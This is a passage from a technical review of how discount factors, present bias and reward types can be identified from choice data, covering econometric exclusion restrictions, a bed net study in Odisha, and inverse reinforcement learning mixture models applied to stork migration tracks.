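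Most applied studies fix the discount factor γ between 0.9 and 0.99 instead of estimating it. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) point out in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* that studies that estimate it often find lower values. To estimate γ, an analyst has to know something about the rewards in advance.

### What an exclusion restriction adds

An exclusion restriction is an assumption that some variable changes the future consequences of an action but not its immediate value. A café's loyalty card provides a hypothetical example. Some customers have one empty space on their card, so buying a coffee today earns them a voucher for a free coffee on the next visit. Others have two empty spaces, so buying today earns them nothing. All cards expire after the next visit. The coffee's taste and price are the same in both cases, so the analyst assumes that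 its immediate value is too.

Customers' choices on the next visit show how much the voucher is worth. If not buying has a value of 0, the value of a visit to a soft-optimal customer is −λ times the logarithm of the probability of not buying. Suppose customers decline a coffee 10% of the time with a voucher and 50% of the time without one. The visit is then worth 2.30λ with a voucher and 0.69λ without, so the voucher adds 1.61λ to the value of that visit.

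On today's visit, the log odds of buying are therefore higher by 1.61γ for a customer with one empty space than for a customer with two. The temperature λ cancels if it is the same on both visits. If customers with two empty spaces buy half the time, those with one will buy 76% of the time if γ = 0.7 and 82% of the time if γ = 0.95. An analyst who observes 76% can conclude that γ is 0.7.

The exclusion restriction rules out a dislike of buying coffee on a nearly full card. Without the restriction, the analyst could keep γ at 0.95 and infer that these customers have such a dislike, of size 0.40 if λ = 1. A mixture over rewards would include this kind of dislike as a separate type.

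If an analyst assumes that customers get no satisfaction from filling a loyalty card, their choices can reveal their discount factor γ, but only if that assumption is true. A customer with γ = 0.7 who gets 0.40 of satisfaction from filling the card will buy 82% of the time and look like someone with γ = 0.95. The analyst will then mistake a difference in values for a difference in patience.

The comparison also doesn't show why someone gives the future less weight. A customer with γ = 0.95 who thinks there is a 74% chance that the café will honour the voucher will also buy 76% of the time. A customer who never thinks about the next visit will buy equally often with either card, as if γ were 0. An exclusion restriction can separate values from everything that lowers the weight of the future, but the analyst needs other evidence to tell impatience from false beliefs or short planning.

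*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) describes a real case that resembles the loyalty card. Under a US drug insurance plan, patients paid 25% of their costs until total spending for the year reached $2,510, and then paid the full price up to $5,726. A prescription costs the patient the same at any point below the threshold, but near the threshold, each purchase brings the full price closer. A patient who cuts back before reaching it must give some weight to the future.

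### Why the answer may not be unique

Abbring and Daljord proved that one exclusion restriction in general only narrows γ down to a list of separate values, which is finite if the analyst can rule out values very close to 1. Researchers have often assumed that one such restriction determines γ.

The loyalty card is unusually simple because nothing matters after the next visit. When the future is longer, the value of reaching a state itself depends on γ. For two states x₁ and x₂ in which an action has the same immediate value, the condition becomes

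log odds in x₁ − log odds in x₂ = γ D (I + γP + γ²P² + …) m

Here m lists the negative log probability of the reference action in each state, P holds the transition probabilities under that action, and I is the identity matrix. D is the change in next-state probabilities from choosing the action instead of the reference action in x₁, minus the same change in x₂. The analyst can estimate m, P and D from the data, so γ is the only unknown. For the loyalty card, all terms after the first are zero and Dm is 1.61.

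With the extra terms, the right-hand side can rise and then fall as γ increases, so more than one γ can match the data. In an example with three states, Abbring and Daljord suppose that people take an action 50% of the time in one state and 49% in another, a difference in log odds of 0.04. Discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit this difference exactly, because people could care little about futures that differ by about 0.12 in value or care a lot about futures that differ by only about 0.04.

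Each solution has its own reward function, and both reward functions satisfy the restriction. If the true discount factor were 0.34, an analyst who assumed the conventional 0.95 would fit the choices perfectly but infer the wrong rewards. Hao and colleagues show that the number of solutions below 1 is at most one less than the number of states, so this example can have no more than two.

Some problems have a single solution. In Rust's best-known application, Harold Zurcher manages a fleet of buses and decides when to replace each engine. A new engine resets the mileage to zero, so the future after a replacement is the same whatever the mileage was before. This removes the later terms and leaves one possible γ. But the restriction requires a bus to cost the same to run at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord acknowledge is doubtful here.

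A second exclusion restriction usually helps. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, one restriction allows discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90 and the other allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. But this requires knowing the choice probabilities very precisely. When they changed the probabilities by less than a percentage point, as sampling error might, no discount factor satisfied both restrictions. Those that came close ran from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.79 to 0.91, so an analyst could not tell whether the group was very impatient or fairly patient.

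Exclusion restrictions also make the model testable. If no γ between 0 and 1 fits the data, some assumption is wrong. But a false restriction can fit perfectly at the wrong γ, as it does for the customer who enjoys filling the card, so the analyst has to defend the restriction with knowledge from outside the data.

A deadline can replace a variable like the number of empty spaces. If rewards stay the same over time, choices in the last period reveal them, because there is no future to consider. Choices in the second-to-last period then reveal γ. Here the excluded variable is time, which affects an action's future value but not its immediate value. Abbring and Daljord prove that restrictions of this kind also leave a finite number of solutions.

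### Separating present bias from impatience

With present bias there are two unknowns, β and γ. In the second-to-last period, people give the final period a weight of βγ, so their choices can reveal only the product. One period earlier, they give the final period a weight of βγ², which can separate β from γ. For example, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 give the next two periods weights of 0.40 and 0.20, while β = 0.5 and γ = 0.8 give them weights of 0.40 and 0.32. The analyst therefore needs at least three periods and two exclusion restrictions.

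Fang and Wang proposed a method of this kind in 2015 for people who may be partly naive about their present bias. They applied it to women's decisions about whether to have a mammogram, and reported evidence of present bias and naivety. They also claimed to have proved that exclusion restrictions "generically" identify the model, meaning in all but exceptional cases. Abbring and Daljord showed that this claim has no content, because a model can meet Fang and Wang's definition of generic identification without being identified anywhere. They also showed that the proof is incorrect. This removes the theoretical support for the mammography estimates but does not show that they are wrong. Abbring and colleagues think the model may well be identified.

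Abbring and colleagues use a different argument for sophisticated people. Each exclusion restriction gives one polynomial equation in β and γ, whose coefficients the analyst can compute from the data. Two such equations have a limited number of common solutions unless they share a factor, in which case there may be infinitely many. The limit can be high. It is 9 × 9 = 81 with ten periods and both restrictions in the first, and the square of the number of states when there is no final period.

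Simulations by Abbring and colleagues suggest that imprecise estimates are a bigger problem than multiple solutions. They drew 100 datasets, each with a million people making choices over three periods, with β = 0.80 and γ = 0.50. The estimates of the product βγ were close to 0.40, but the separate estimates of β and γ were spread along the curve βγ = 0.40, because only one term in the equations distinguishes the two parameters. They recommend looking instead for direct signs of preference reversals, such as a willingness to give up future options.

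An analyst who only wants to know whether two groups share the same values can tolerate confusion between discounting and values if most consequences arrive one step later, because only the product of the discount factor and the reward then matters. The confusion does more harm when important consequences arrive later than that.

Tsubota's 2021 paper *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* reaches a stronger conclusion for a sophisticated person who faces a known final period, such as a deadline. It shows that changes in the person's choices as that period approaches uniquely determine β, γ and the rewards. This result assumes that the person's tastes don't change as the deadline approaches, which may be false for a student finishing a thesis.

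### Using the shape of the rewards

An analyst who can't claim that two rewards are equal can sometimes still say which is larger. Hao and colleagues show how much this helps to narrow the possible values of γ. For each value, the analyst works out the rewards that fit the choices and discards the value if those rewards break a rule from economic theory. One such rule is that a farmer's profit from a crop should not fall when the crop's price rises.

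Suppose the analyst of the loyalty card knows only that filling a card is never unpleasant and adds at most 0.2 to the value of buying. If customers with one empty space buy 76% of the time and λ = 1, a γ above 0.70 would imply that they dislike filling the card, and a γ below 0.58 would imply that filling it adds more than 0.2. The analyst can therefore narrow γ to between 0.58 and 0.70, which rules out 0.95.

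Rules written as equations narrow the range of possible values for γ more than inequalities do. For instance, a rule that doubling all prices must double a firm's costs may leave only a few possible values, or one. Hao and colleagues also show that such rules can determine γ without fixing the reward of a reference action. This is useful because setting that reward to zero, as is usually done, can affect predictions about new situations.

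They applied the method to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. Some fields switch between crops more regularly than others, so they allowed for hidden types, each with its own rewards and its own γ. One type planted corn after corn about 40% of the time. For this type, assuming that the payoff rises with market profitability puts γ between 0.681 and 0.848. An analyst who assumed the conventional 0.95, which is well above this range, would have inferred payoffs for these farmers that do not always rise with profitability.

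### Counting types before explaining them

The methods so far require the choice probabilities of each kind of person, but in an unlabelled pool an analyst sees only a mixture of them. Kasahara and Shimotsu worked out in 2009 when the analyst can recover the parts. In the simplest case, where each action changes the state in the same way for everyone, they require:

- at least three observations of each person over time, or about six if a choice also depends on the previous one;
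- at least as many distinct states as there are types;
- types that respond differently enough to changes in the state.

The fork, with equal numbers of patient and impatient people, shows why repeated observations matter. Together, they pick the far goal 55% of the time. If everyone were alike, about 30% of people would pick it on both of two visits. Instead, about 46% would, because the patient people pick it almost every time. An excess like this means there are at least two types of people.

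*Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models* (Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi, 2025) extends this check to more types by arranging the frequencies of single choices and pairs of choices in a matrix. The number of types is at least the rank of the matrix. It equals the rank if there are enough states and no type's choice probabilities are a weighted combination of the others'. For instance, a third group that always behaved like an even mix of the patient and impatient people would not raise the rank. The analyst can't rule out such combinations because the types are hidden.

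This procedure counts kinds of behaviour, so the analyst again needs an exclusion restriction to tell whether each group's behaviour comes from its values or its discounting.

Mahajan and colleagues combine the two tasks. They use a signal of type, such as a survey answer, instead of a long record for each person. The signal must be related to a person's type but add no information about their choices once the type is known. The method then recovers each type's choice probabilities and share of the population, but not any particular person's type.

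### Bed nets in Odisha

Mahajan and colleagues used their model to study demand for insecticide-treated bed nets in rural Odisha, the Indian state with the most malaria. In 2007 a micro-lender offered nets on credit to its clients in 47 villages. A single net cost 173 rupees, when a day's farm work paid about 50. It needed fresh insecticide every six months, which cost 15 rupees each time. For 203 rupees, a client could instead buy a net with two re-treatments included. This was a commitment contract, designed for people who expected to put off re-treating the net. The researchers kept 566 of the original 621 households, excluding those they could not find again and those with unusual or unclear purchases.

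Just over half of the households bought a net, and the buyers split almost evenly between the two contracts. After six months, owners had re-treated 92% of the nets sold with prepaid re-treatment but only 36% of the others. After a year, the figures were 84% and 19%.

The excluded variable was people's beliefs. Before the sale, interviewers asked respondents to hold up zero to ten fingers to show how likely an adult was to catch malaria in the next year with no net, an untreated net and a treated net. They also asked about future income. The researchers assumed that these beliefs affect the decision to buy only through what the household expects to happen later. Two households that differ only in how much protection they expect are then like two café customers with different cards.

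The signal of each respondent's type came from questions about money. For example, some respondents preferred 10 rupees in one month to 16 rupees in four months, but preferred the 16 rupees when both payments were delayed by another three months. A quarter of respondents reversed their preference in this way at least once. Mahajan and colleagues treat a reversal as an imperfect sign of present bias, because someone who misunderstood the questions might also reverse.

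The model allows for time-consistent, naive and sophisticated households, and what the analyst can infer from their choices depends on the type. For every household, the analyst can infer the product βγ from later decisions. For a time-consistent household, β is 1, so this product is γ. A sophisticated household expects to apply βγ again in its later decisions. Since the analyst already knows βγ, they can infer γ separately from the household's first decision. A naive household expects to apply γ alone, which the analyst doesn't know, and several combinations of β and γ may lead to the same first decision. The analyst can therefore infer only a range for β and γ, unless they assume that naive households have the same γ as another type. If people can be partly aware of their bias, perceived β becomes a third unknown, and the analyst can infer only ranges for all three.

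In the application, Mahajan and colleagues assumed that all three types exist and have the same γ, and that people are either fully aware of their bias or not aware of it at all. They estimated γ at 0.999 for a six-month period. The table gives their other main results.

| | Time-consistent | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of households | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| Present-bias factor β | 1 (by definition) | 0.06 | 0.16 |
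| Share of purchases | 67% | 25% | 8% |

An analyst who ignored present bias would have to assume, to explain the naive households' choices, that they mind future malaria only about 6% as much as they actually do. Grouping these households by inferred reward would then produce a large group that seemed hardly to care about the disease.

The commitment contract was no better at distinguishing the types. Naive households bought it slightly more often than sophisticated ones, although it was designed for people who foresee that they will delay. When Mahajan and colleagues instead treated the survey answers and the choice of contract as exact indicators of type, the estimated γ fell to 0.08 and the present bias disappeared.

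### When tastes look like present bias

The households also differed in their tastes. The estimated value of buying or re-treating a net, apart from its effects on income and illness, was positive for time-consistent households and negative for the two biased types. To test what happens if the model ignores such differences, Mahajan and colleagues removed the separate tastes for each type, along with household characteristics such as size and wealth. The estimates of β for the two biased types fell from 0.06 and 0.16 to about 0.01, and the estimate of γ fell from 0.999 to 0.03.

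This is the reverse of the error that produces spurious reward types. For example, suppose a net costs 1 now and prevents an expected loss of 4 later. A household that has no present bias but puts the discomfort of sleeping under a net at 2.4 will value buying one at −1 − 2.4 + 4 = 0.6. A model that leaves out the discomfort can match this value only if −1 + 4β = 0.6, which gives β = 0.4. The household will seem strongly present-biased when it actually finds nets uncomfortable. Letting discounting vary between people while holding values fixed is therefore no safer than letting only values vary.

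The test can't show how much of the change was due to differences between the types, because it removed household characteristics at the same time. The new estimates are also very imprecise, and values so close to 0.01 may only reflect the edge of the range that the researchers' program searched.

Forcing everyone into one time-consistent type had a similar effect, lowering the estimated γ to 0.01. In simulated populations with three types and a true γ of 0.99, imposing a single type also made the estimate far too low. This supports the claim that the real population is mixed, but it doesn't show that present bias separates the groups.

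### How far to trust the bed net estimates

The shares of the three types are less informative than three separate estimates would be, because the model calculates them all from one number, ψ. The share is ψ² for time-consistent households, 2ψ(1 − ψ) for naive ones and (1 − ψ)² for sophisticated ones. Setting ψ = 0.6 gives exactly 36%, 48% and 16%. Whatever the data, the naive share could not exceed half, and it could not change without changing the other two.

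The survey answers also barely helped to identify households' types. The method requires the share of each type to vary with those answers, but the estimated share of time-consistent households was 36% among respondents who never reversed and 35% among those who did. One reason may be that every payment in the survey was at least a month away. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, β multiplies all future payments by the same factor, so it should not cause a reversal unless a month's delay still counts as the present. With such a weak signal, the separation of types must depend heavily on the assumed formulas for rewards and shares.

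Beliefs are a more promising excluded variable, but they may not satisfy the restriction. Someone who trusts nets may sleep better from the first night, which is an immediate benefit. People who care more about their health may learn more about nets, and what people want may also influence what they believe, as it did in Qiao's experiment. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails if beliefs affect current utility directly or depend on preferences.

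Respondents may also have exaggerated their answers. About three quarters indicated that an adult without a net was certain to catch malaria within a year, or that a treated net removed the risk entirely. If holding up ten fingers was partly a way of agreeing strongly, the model overstates the benefit people expected, and so it also overstates the bias required to explain why they didn't buy. If the true expected benefit was half as large, β would roughly double, but it would still be very low for naive households.

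The theory needs at least three periods, and the application has four. Nobody makes a decision in the last one, so the usual argument that final choices reveal rewards does not apply directly, and Mahajan and colleagues had to assume a particular formula for the rewards. With only 566 households, they also did not test how many types there were. In their simulations, samples of 300 or more gave estimates close to the truth when the types were known. With hidden types the estimates varied more, and in small samples they were least accurate when naive and sophisticated people had different values of β, as in the preferred model. When time-consistent households were allowed their own γ, the estimates of β became 0.10 for naive households and 0.05 for sophisticated ones, so it is uncertain even which group has the higher β.

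β values of 0.06 and 0.16 are far below most other estimates. Mahajan and colleagues cite estimates of 0.55 for gym attendance in a US city and about 0.37 for preventive care for high blood pressure in rural Punjab. Those studies did not separate out people without present bias, which explains part of the gap. The average β across all the households in Odisha is about 0.41, close to the Punjab figure.

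Clients bought the nets on credit and had a year to repay, but the model treats the price as an immediate cost. Mahajan and colleagues argue that modelling the loan would make the estimated bias even stronger. But present bias may not have been the main reason households refused. If repayment and protection both lie in the future, β reduces them equally, so a household that thinks a net is worth its price should accept the loan however present-biased it is. Almost half of the households refused, perhaps because they disliked debt, distrusted the lender or did not want a net.

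Asking households to order nets months before both delivery and the first payment would help separate these explanations. A household that values the protection and is merely present-biased should accept, but one that dislikes nets or debt should still refuse.

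## Mixture models that separate values from biases

In the bed net study, each type of household had its own tastes and its own present bias, so a single label determined both. A crossed mixture gives each demonstrator two labels, one for the reward function and one for the way of deciding. Any reward function can be combined with any way of deciding, and everyone with the same reward label has the same reward function. Four reward functions and three ways of deciding can then describe twelve kinds of behaviour without twelve reward types.

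Zhu and colleagues built a model of this kind in which the second label is the temperature λ. It covers only one bias, arguably the simplest, but they worked out the theory in full and tested it on animals.

### Crossing rewards with temperatures

The model has K reward functions and H temperatures. Each trajectory τ belongs to one combination of reward k and temperature h, which stays fixed from start to finish, and a share ω_kh of the population has that combination:

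P(τ) = Σ_k Σ_h ω_kh P(τ | r_k, λ_h)

The fitting procedure alternates between calculating how probable each combination is for each trajectory and adjusting the shares, rewards and temperatures to fit. Careful and careless demonstrators with the same goal both contribute to the estimate of that goal's reward, and demonstrators with different goals contribute to the estimate of each temperature. The analyst repeats this for several values of K and H and keeps the pair with the best Bayesian information criterion (BIC) score.

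Shaping and scaling would make the labels meaningless, so Zhu and colleagues impose two constraints. In every state, a weighted average of the reward over the available actions must be zero, which removes shaping. The weighted average of the squared reward over all states and actions must be one, which fixes the scale. They prove that every pair of reward and temperature has exactly one equivalent pair that meets both constraints, unless the demonstrator chooses completely at random.

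They also prove that long enough trajectories determine K, H, the rewards, the temperatures and the shares. Over a very long trajectory, the fraction of time spent on each action in each state reveals the policy, and under the two constraints the policy reveals the reward and the temperature. To get from endless trajectories to finite ones, they write the probability of a trajectory as a product of matrices with KH × n rows, where n is the number of states. Two such formulas that agree on all sequences up to a certain length, which depends on the size of their matrices, must also agree on all longer ones. For two populations with the same K and H, a length of

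T ≥ 2KHn − 1

is enough, if every state can be reached from every other. With two rewards, two temperatures and 80 states, that is 639 steps. The guarantee assumes that the analyst knows the exact probability of every trajectory, and shorter records may also be enough.

### Why extra reward types cannot stand in for temperature

The earlier result about reward-only mixtures follows. A mixture with KH rewards and one temperature can give every trajectory the same probability as a crossed mixture with H temperatures only if both have the same number of temperatures, which requires H to be one.

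Zhu and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions. Some people take their favourite action 98% of the time. Others have the same reward but a higher temperature, so they take it 40% of the time and each alternative 30% of the time. If a model gives both groups the same temperature, a temperature low enough to produce the 98% is too low for the second group. Every reward must have the same size, so at least one action must be much worse than another. The most even behaviour possible at that temperature is to split almost all choices between two actions and take the third about 0.5% of the time.

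This depends on the rewards having a fixed size. If they could have any size, the analyst could set a common temperature of 1 and divide each reward by its original temperature. A mixture of KH rewards would then match the crossed mixture exactly. The analyst would find up to KH reward types, but these would fall into K groups whose members were multiples of one another. Rescaling the rewards before comparing them would therefore recover the right number. The proof applies to reward-only mixtures with fixed-size rewards, but a method that fixes only the temperature can partly avoid its conclusion.

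### What the simulations recovered

Zhu and colleagues simulated agents on an 8 by 10 grid. Each agent headed for one of two corners at a temperature of 0.5 or 1.5, which gives four combinations. The table shows averages over 50 runs with 300 trajectories each. Agreement is the adjusted Rand index for the four combinations on new trajectories, and reward error is on a scale where each reward has size one.

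| Steps per trajectory | Agreement | Reward error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.117 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.045 |
| 500 | 0.88 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.017 |

With ten steps per trajectory, raising the number of trajectories from 50 to 300 cut the reward error from 0.28 to 0.12 but barely improved agreement, which rose from 0.32 to 0.34. More demonstrators help in estimating the rewards they share, but don't make any single short trajectory easier to classify. Katupilla and Lakshminath got the opposite result, with good grouping but poor reward estimates.

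With 1,000 steps per trajectory, BIC also chose the right number of both rewards and temperatures for the crossed model in 90% to 100% of runs, depending on the population. In a population with three rewards and a single temperature, it added a false temperature in only one run of 50. The model did not need every combination of reward and temperature to be present. When one combination was absent, its estimated share averaged 0.2%, and when its true share was 2%, the estimate averaged 2.0%.

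The fitting procedure was less reliable with three rewards and two temperatures. With 300 trajectories, the average reward error rose from 0.07 when each had 100 steps to 0.18 when each had 2,000. Longer trajectories should not make the estimates worse, so the procedure probably stopped at a poor solution in some runs. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

### What the storks show

The 140 tracks from 79 white storks record daily positions between August and October. Zhu and colleagues divided the birds' route through western Europe and Africa into 7,893 square cells, each 20 km wide. Each day, a bird moves in one of eight directions or stays in its cell. The reward has five weights: two for the next day's expected coordinates, two for the squares of those coordinates, and one for staying put.

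The table shows how many BIC points each model scored above the best one (lower is better).

| Reward types | 1 temperature | 2 temperatures | 3 temperatures | 4 temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 711 | 281 | 220 | 178 |
| 2 | 291 | 82 | 44 | 43 |
| 3 | 179 | 32 | 2 | 22 |
| 4 | 198 | 25 | 0 | 14 |
| 5 | 204 | 47 | 25 | 6 |

The first column shows that a shared temperature worsened the fit without inflating the number of reward types. The preferred number of reward types is three with one temperature, four with two or three temperatures, and five with four temperatures.

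Even so, differences in reward and differences in temperature can partly substitute for each other. A model with one reward and four temperatures scores 178, almost the same as a model with three rewards and one temperature. An analyst who considered only these two models could not tell whether the storks differed in what they valued or in how consistently they pursued it. Models that allow both kinds of difference score far better than either.

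The fixed reward size probably explains why the number of rewards did not grow. With the BIC penalty removed from the scores, adding a fourth reward to the model with three rewards and one temperature raises the log likelihood by only about 3 nats, while adding two temperatures raises it by about 108. A fourth reward of the same size could send birds somewhere new, but the less regular birds required a weaker copy of an existing reward, which the fixed size did not allow.

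The result might have been different if the rewards could have been any size. Only nine of the twelve combinations in the selected model have a noticeable share of the tracks, so nine freely scaled rewards with one temperature could reproduce it almost exactly. That model would have 53 parameters instead of 30 and would score about 114 on the table's scale, which is worse than the crossed model but 65 points better than the best common-temperature model that Zhu and colleagues fitted. Fewer free rewards might do better still, so the calculation doesn't settle how many types an analyst who used free rewards would report. But some of those types could well be the same reward at different strengths. The fitted temperatures run from 0.54 to 1.05, so among birds with the same reward, the most regular would seem to care almost twice as much as the least regular.

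### What the stork labels mean

Two of the four reward types favour flying southwest, one with more stops than the other. A third favours staying in the north, and the fourth favours going further south. The scores only weakly support a fourth type, and just six tracks belong to it, all at the highest temperature.

Individual labels are probably uncertain too. The tracks average about 74 steps, but guaranteed identification requires 189,431 steps for four rewards, three temperatures and 7,893 states. That bound is very conservative, especially for a reward with only five weights. The simulation with two rewards and four temperatures is a better guide. With 200 trajectories of 50 or 100 steps, it gave an agreement of about 0.25. BIC also treats the 140 tracks as independent, although many come from the same birds in different years.

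Zhu and colleagues found that birds in the more direct southwestward type were younger, averaging 0.2 years old, compared with 2.4 years in the type that stays north. Each extra year of age was associated with a 10.8 percentage point higher probability of belonging to the northern type. They suggest that access to food may help explain this, citing Martins and colleagues (2024), who found that adult storks outcompeted juveniles at landfills and ate nearly four times as much in the main feeding areas.

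If that explanation is right, old and young birds may value food equally but differ in how much they can get by staying. The model leaves out food and competition and gives every bird the same transition probabilities, so it can represent this difference only as a preference for the north. By the definition used for the clinicians, the two types would be spurious, even though the model handles temperature correctly.

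A difference in patience could have a similar effect, because Zhu and colleagues set γ to 0.95 per day for every bird. At that rate, a place thirty days away counts for 21% of its value. For a bird with γ = 0.9, it would count for only 4%, and the bird might stay north even if it liked the south as much as the others did. The analysis doesn't test this, and the feeding data suggest that access to food is the more likely explanation.

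The temperature label may also be misleading, because some of what the model treats as randomness may be a deliberate search. Birds with higher temperatures tended to fly ahead of others in their reward type. Zhu and colleagues connect this to earlier work in which storks at the front of a flock circled irregularly, apparently searching for rising air, while those behind followed more smoothly.

### A shared reward with individual departures

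An older design replaces the two labels with a shared reward and each demonstrator's deviation from it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) assume that the analyst knows who produced each demonstration. Demonstrator i acts on the reward r + εᵢ, where r is the true reward and εᵢ is a personal error, with an individual level of precision (inverse temperature). The method jointly estimates the true reward, the errors and the precision levels, then returns a policy based on r.

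It works well for learning a task from imperfect teachers. On a simulated grid, its policy earned 30% more on average than the policy from a method that treats all demonstrations as equally good. In the game *Lunar Lander*, with imprecise and inaccurate demonstrators, its policy earned 34% more than the best demonstrator. Without the individual terms, the same algorithm earned 19% less than the best demonstrator.

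The method separates values from errors by assuming that every personal departure εᵢ from the shared reward r is a mistake. This assumption cannot be tested against the data. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward maximises the likelihood, but other rewards do so equally well. For example, adding an amount to r and subtracting it from everyone's εᵢ changes nobody's behaviour. They penalise large departures to keep the method from setting r to zero and explaining all behaviour through the departures.

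In the three-cell chain, such a penalty would split the difference. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.95 infers a reward for going on from A and B of 0 for the patient group and −0.36 and −0.50 for the impatient one. With equal numbers in each group, the smallest squared departures come from a shared reward of −0.18 and −0.25, so the supposedly true reward would contain half of the impatience. (This calculation and those in the rest of the section are illustrative.)

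*Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (Chen, Paleja and colleagues, 2020) uses nearly the same formula but interprets it differently. It adds a personal strategy to a shared goal. For example, two tennis players may both want to win, but one prefers to rush the net. The analyst supplies the strategy labels, and a penalty again keeps the personal part small.

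They tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with 20 strategies such as leaning the pole left or right. The inferred goal correlated with the true one at 0.998, against 0.51 for a standard method that fits one reward to everyone. For a simulated hopping robot, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.89. They also had people teach a robot arm three table tennis strokes, and it learned to hit 83% of the balls. The true reward in that test was unknown, so they couldn't compare the inferred one with it.

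Both designs separate what demonstrators share from what is individual, and biases can be either. Beliaev and Pedarsani drew their simulated errors at random around zero in the grid test, and some of the strategies Chen and colleagues used leaned in opposite directions, so the departures tended to cancel out. If everyone in a pool is impatient, the impatience will end up in the shared reward, but if only some people are, one method will treat it as an error and the other as a strategy. Chen and colleagues suggest that personal terms like theirs might capture suboptimal behaviour.

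### Learning the way of deciding from scratch

For all these models, the analyst must specify in advance how people may differ. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning, whatever it was. They simulated an optimal planner and five biased ones (naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident), each with and without noise. They did a separate run for each of the twelve, using 8,000 demonstrations on 14 by 14 grids. They scored each inferred reward by how much true reward an optimal planner would get by pursuing it, as a share of the maximum.

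| Method | Average score over the twelve demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Network learns the planner, some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Network learns the planner, no rewards known | 86.4% |
| Network trained to plan with noise | 79.7% |
| Network trained to plan optimally | 67.0% |
| Exact planner without a network, no bias assumed | 71.9% |

The pessimism about learned planners came from results with the optimal demonstrator, for whom the exact planner scored 98.1% and the learned one about 87%. Over all twelve demonstrators, the learned planner did better, because the exact one scored as little as 8.7% when the demonstrator was noisy. Learning the planner is therefore the worse choice only if the analyst already has a nearly correct model.

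The exact planner also scored between 87% and 99% for the five biased demonstrators without noise, although it ignored their biases. These scores are weak evidence that the inferred rewards could be used to sort people by their values. An optimal planner can score almost the maximum if the inferred reward only identifies the most valuable square, but sorting people also requires the relative value of everything else. The study had no mixed pools, so it did not test whether a network could learn several ways of deciding at once.

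### What a crossed model for patience would need

None of the methods in Zhu and colleagues' comparison sorts unlabelled trajectories by both reward and discount factor. It is easy to write down a model that does, by replacing the temperatures λ_h in the crossed mixture with discount factors γ_l, but much harder to identify it.

The proof for temperature works because a policy determines its reward and temperature once the reward's size is fixed, but it does not determine its discount factor in the same way. At the fork, if a crossed model had far-goal values of 0.76 and 2 and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.7, no amount of data could distinguish 0.76 with 0.95 from 2 with 0.7.

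Centring the rewards would no longer be harmless either, because shaping leaves behaviour unchanged at only one discount factor. A reward shared by people with different discount factors has to be identified by limiting what can be rewarded, for instance to reaching particular goals.

Yao and colleagues found that several experts with a common reward can narrow down one another's discount factors, though they knew which expert produced each demonstration. When the same difference recurs across rewards, a crossed mixture can also explain it with fewer parameters by adding a discount factor than by adding reward types. Suppose a pool has four rewards with five freely scaled weights each. A second discount factor adds five parameters, one for the factor and four for the new shares, while four extra reward types add 24. With 140 tracks, the model with the second discount factor would have a BIC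 about 94 points better even if both models fitted equally well.

This advantage disappears at the original fork, because a reward type there is one number and adds no more parameters than a discount factor. Parsimony also only breaks ties between models that fit the data equally well. If two groups actually valued everything further away less, in a pattern that resembled discounting, the crossed model would wrongly classify them as impatient.

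The analyst therefore needs records of the same outcomes after different delays, or some other exclusion restriction, such as the loyalty card. The model must also keep temperature. If Zhu and colleagues applied their model to the fork with γ fixed at 0.95, it would assign the impatient group a preference for the near goal and a temperature 1.6 times as high as the patient group's, although the two groups have the same reward and the same λ. Adding inference budgets for limited planning would require a further label. Four rewards, three temperatures and three discount factors already make 36 combinations, which leaves fewer than four stork tracks for each.

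### Checks for a suspect cluster

An analyst who already has a set of reward types can test whether two of them might differ only in patience. The four checks below are derived from the results above, not from a published procedure.

The first is to keep the clusters and refit each one separately over a grid of discount factors. As shown earlier, using one factor for both will never merge them. In the three-cell chain, refitting the impatient cluster at 0.7 changes its −0.36 and −0.50 to 0, which matches the patient cluster at 0.95. Changing one number removes both differences, which is some evidence of impatience. If the second group really disliked moving on from A and B by 0.4, the factor that removed the dislike in B would leave about 0.10 of it in A.

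That remainder is small, so it might not show up in a short record. The check is also useless if the analyst can adjust as many discount factors as there are differences to explain. The fork has only one difference, so a suitable discount factor will usually remove it whether or not patience is the cause.

The second check does not require refitting. If one cluster's discount factor is about right, the false-reward formula implies that the two clusters' rewards should differ in proportion to the continuation value. For the impatient cluster in the chain, the expected continuation value is 1.43 after moving on from A and 2.00 after moving on from B, and the inferred dislike is 25% of that value in both cases. A real dislike of 0.4 would be 26% of the continuation value from A but 20% from B.

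This pattern depends on the assumption that stopping earns the same fixed reward in every cell. Someone with γ = 0.95 who expects each move between cells to fail 26% of the time would produce the same pattern. The check can therefore suggest that something lowers the value of future rewards, but it can't identify impatience as the cause.

If the analyst can run an experiment, a more direct method is to change the delays and keep the outcomes the same. Suppose both goals at the fork are three steps away. The impatient group, which took the far path 14% of the time, should now choose the goal worth 2 about 85% of the time. People who really value that goal at 0.76 should choose it about 26% of the time.

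This test would not detect a false belief about the goal itself. Someone who thinks the more valuable goal has only a 30% chance of being available would still choose it just 15% of the time, and would look like a person who doesn't want it. Moving a goal closer also makes the walk less tiring, as well as shortening the delay, so people who dislike walking may change their choices for reasons unrelated to patience.

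The last check is to compare how well two models predict choices in a new environment. One model has two rewards, and the other has one reward and two discount factors. As at the fork, new trajectories from the old environment would not distinguish the models. The new environment must have different delays, and people must plan the same way in both environments, which they may not do if they learn or if the task becomes harder.

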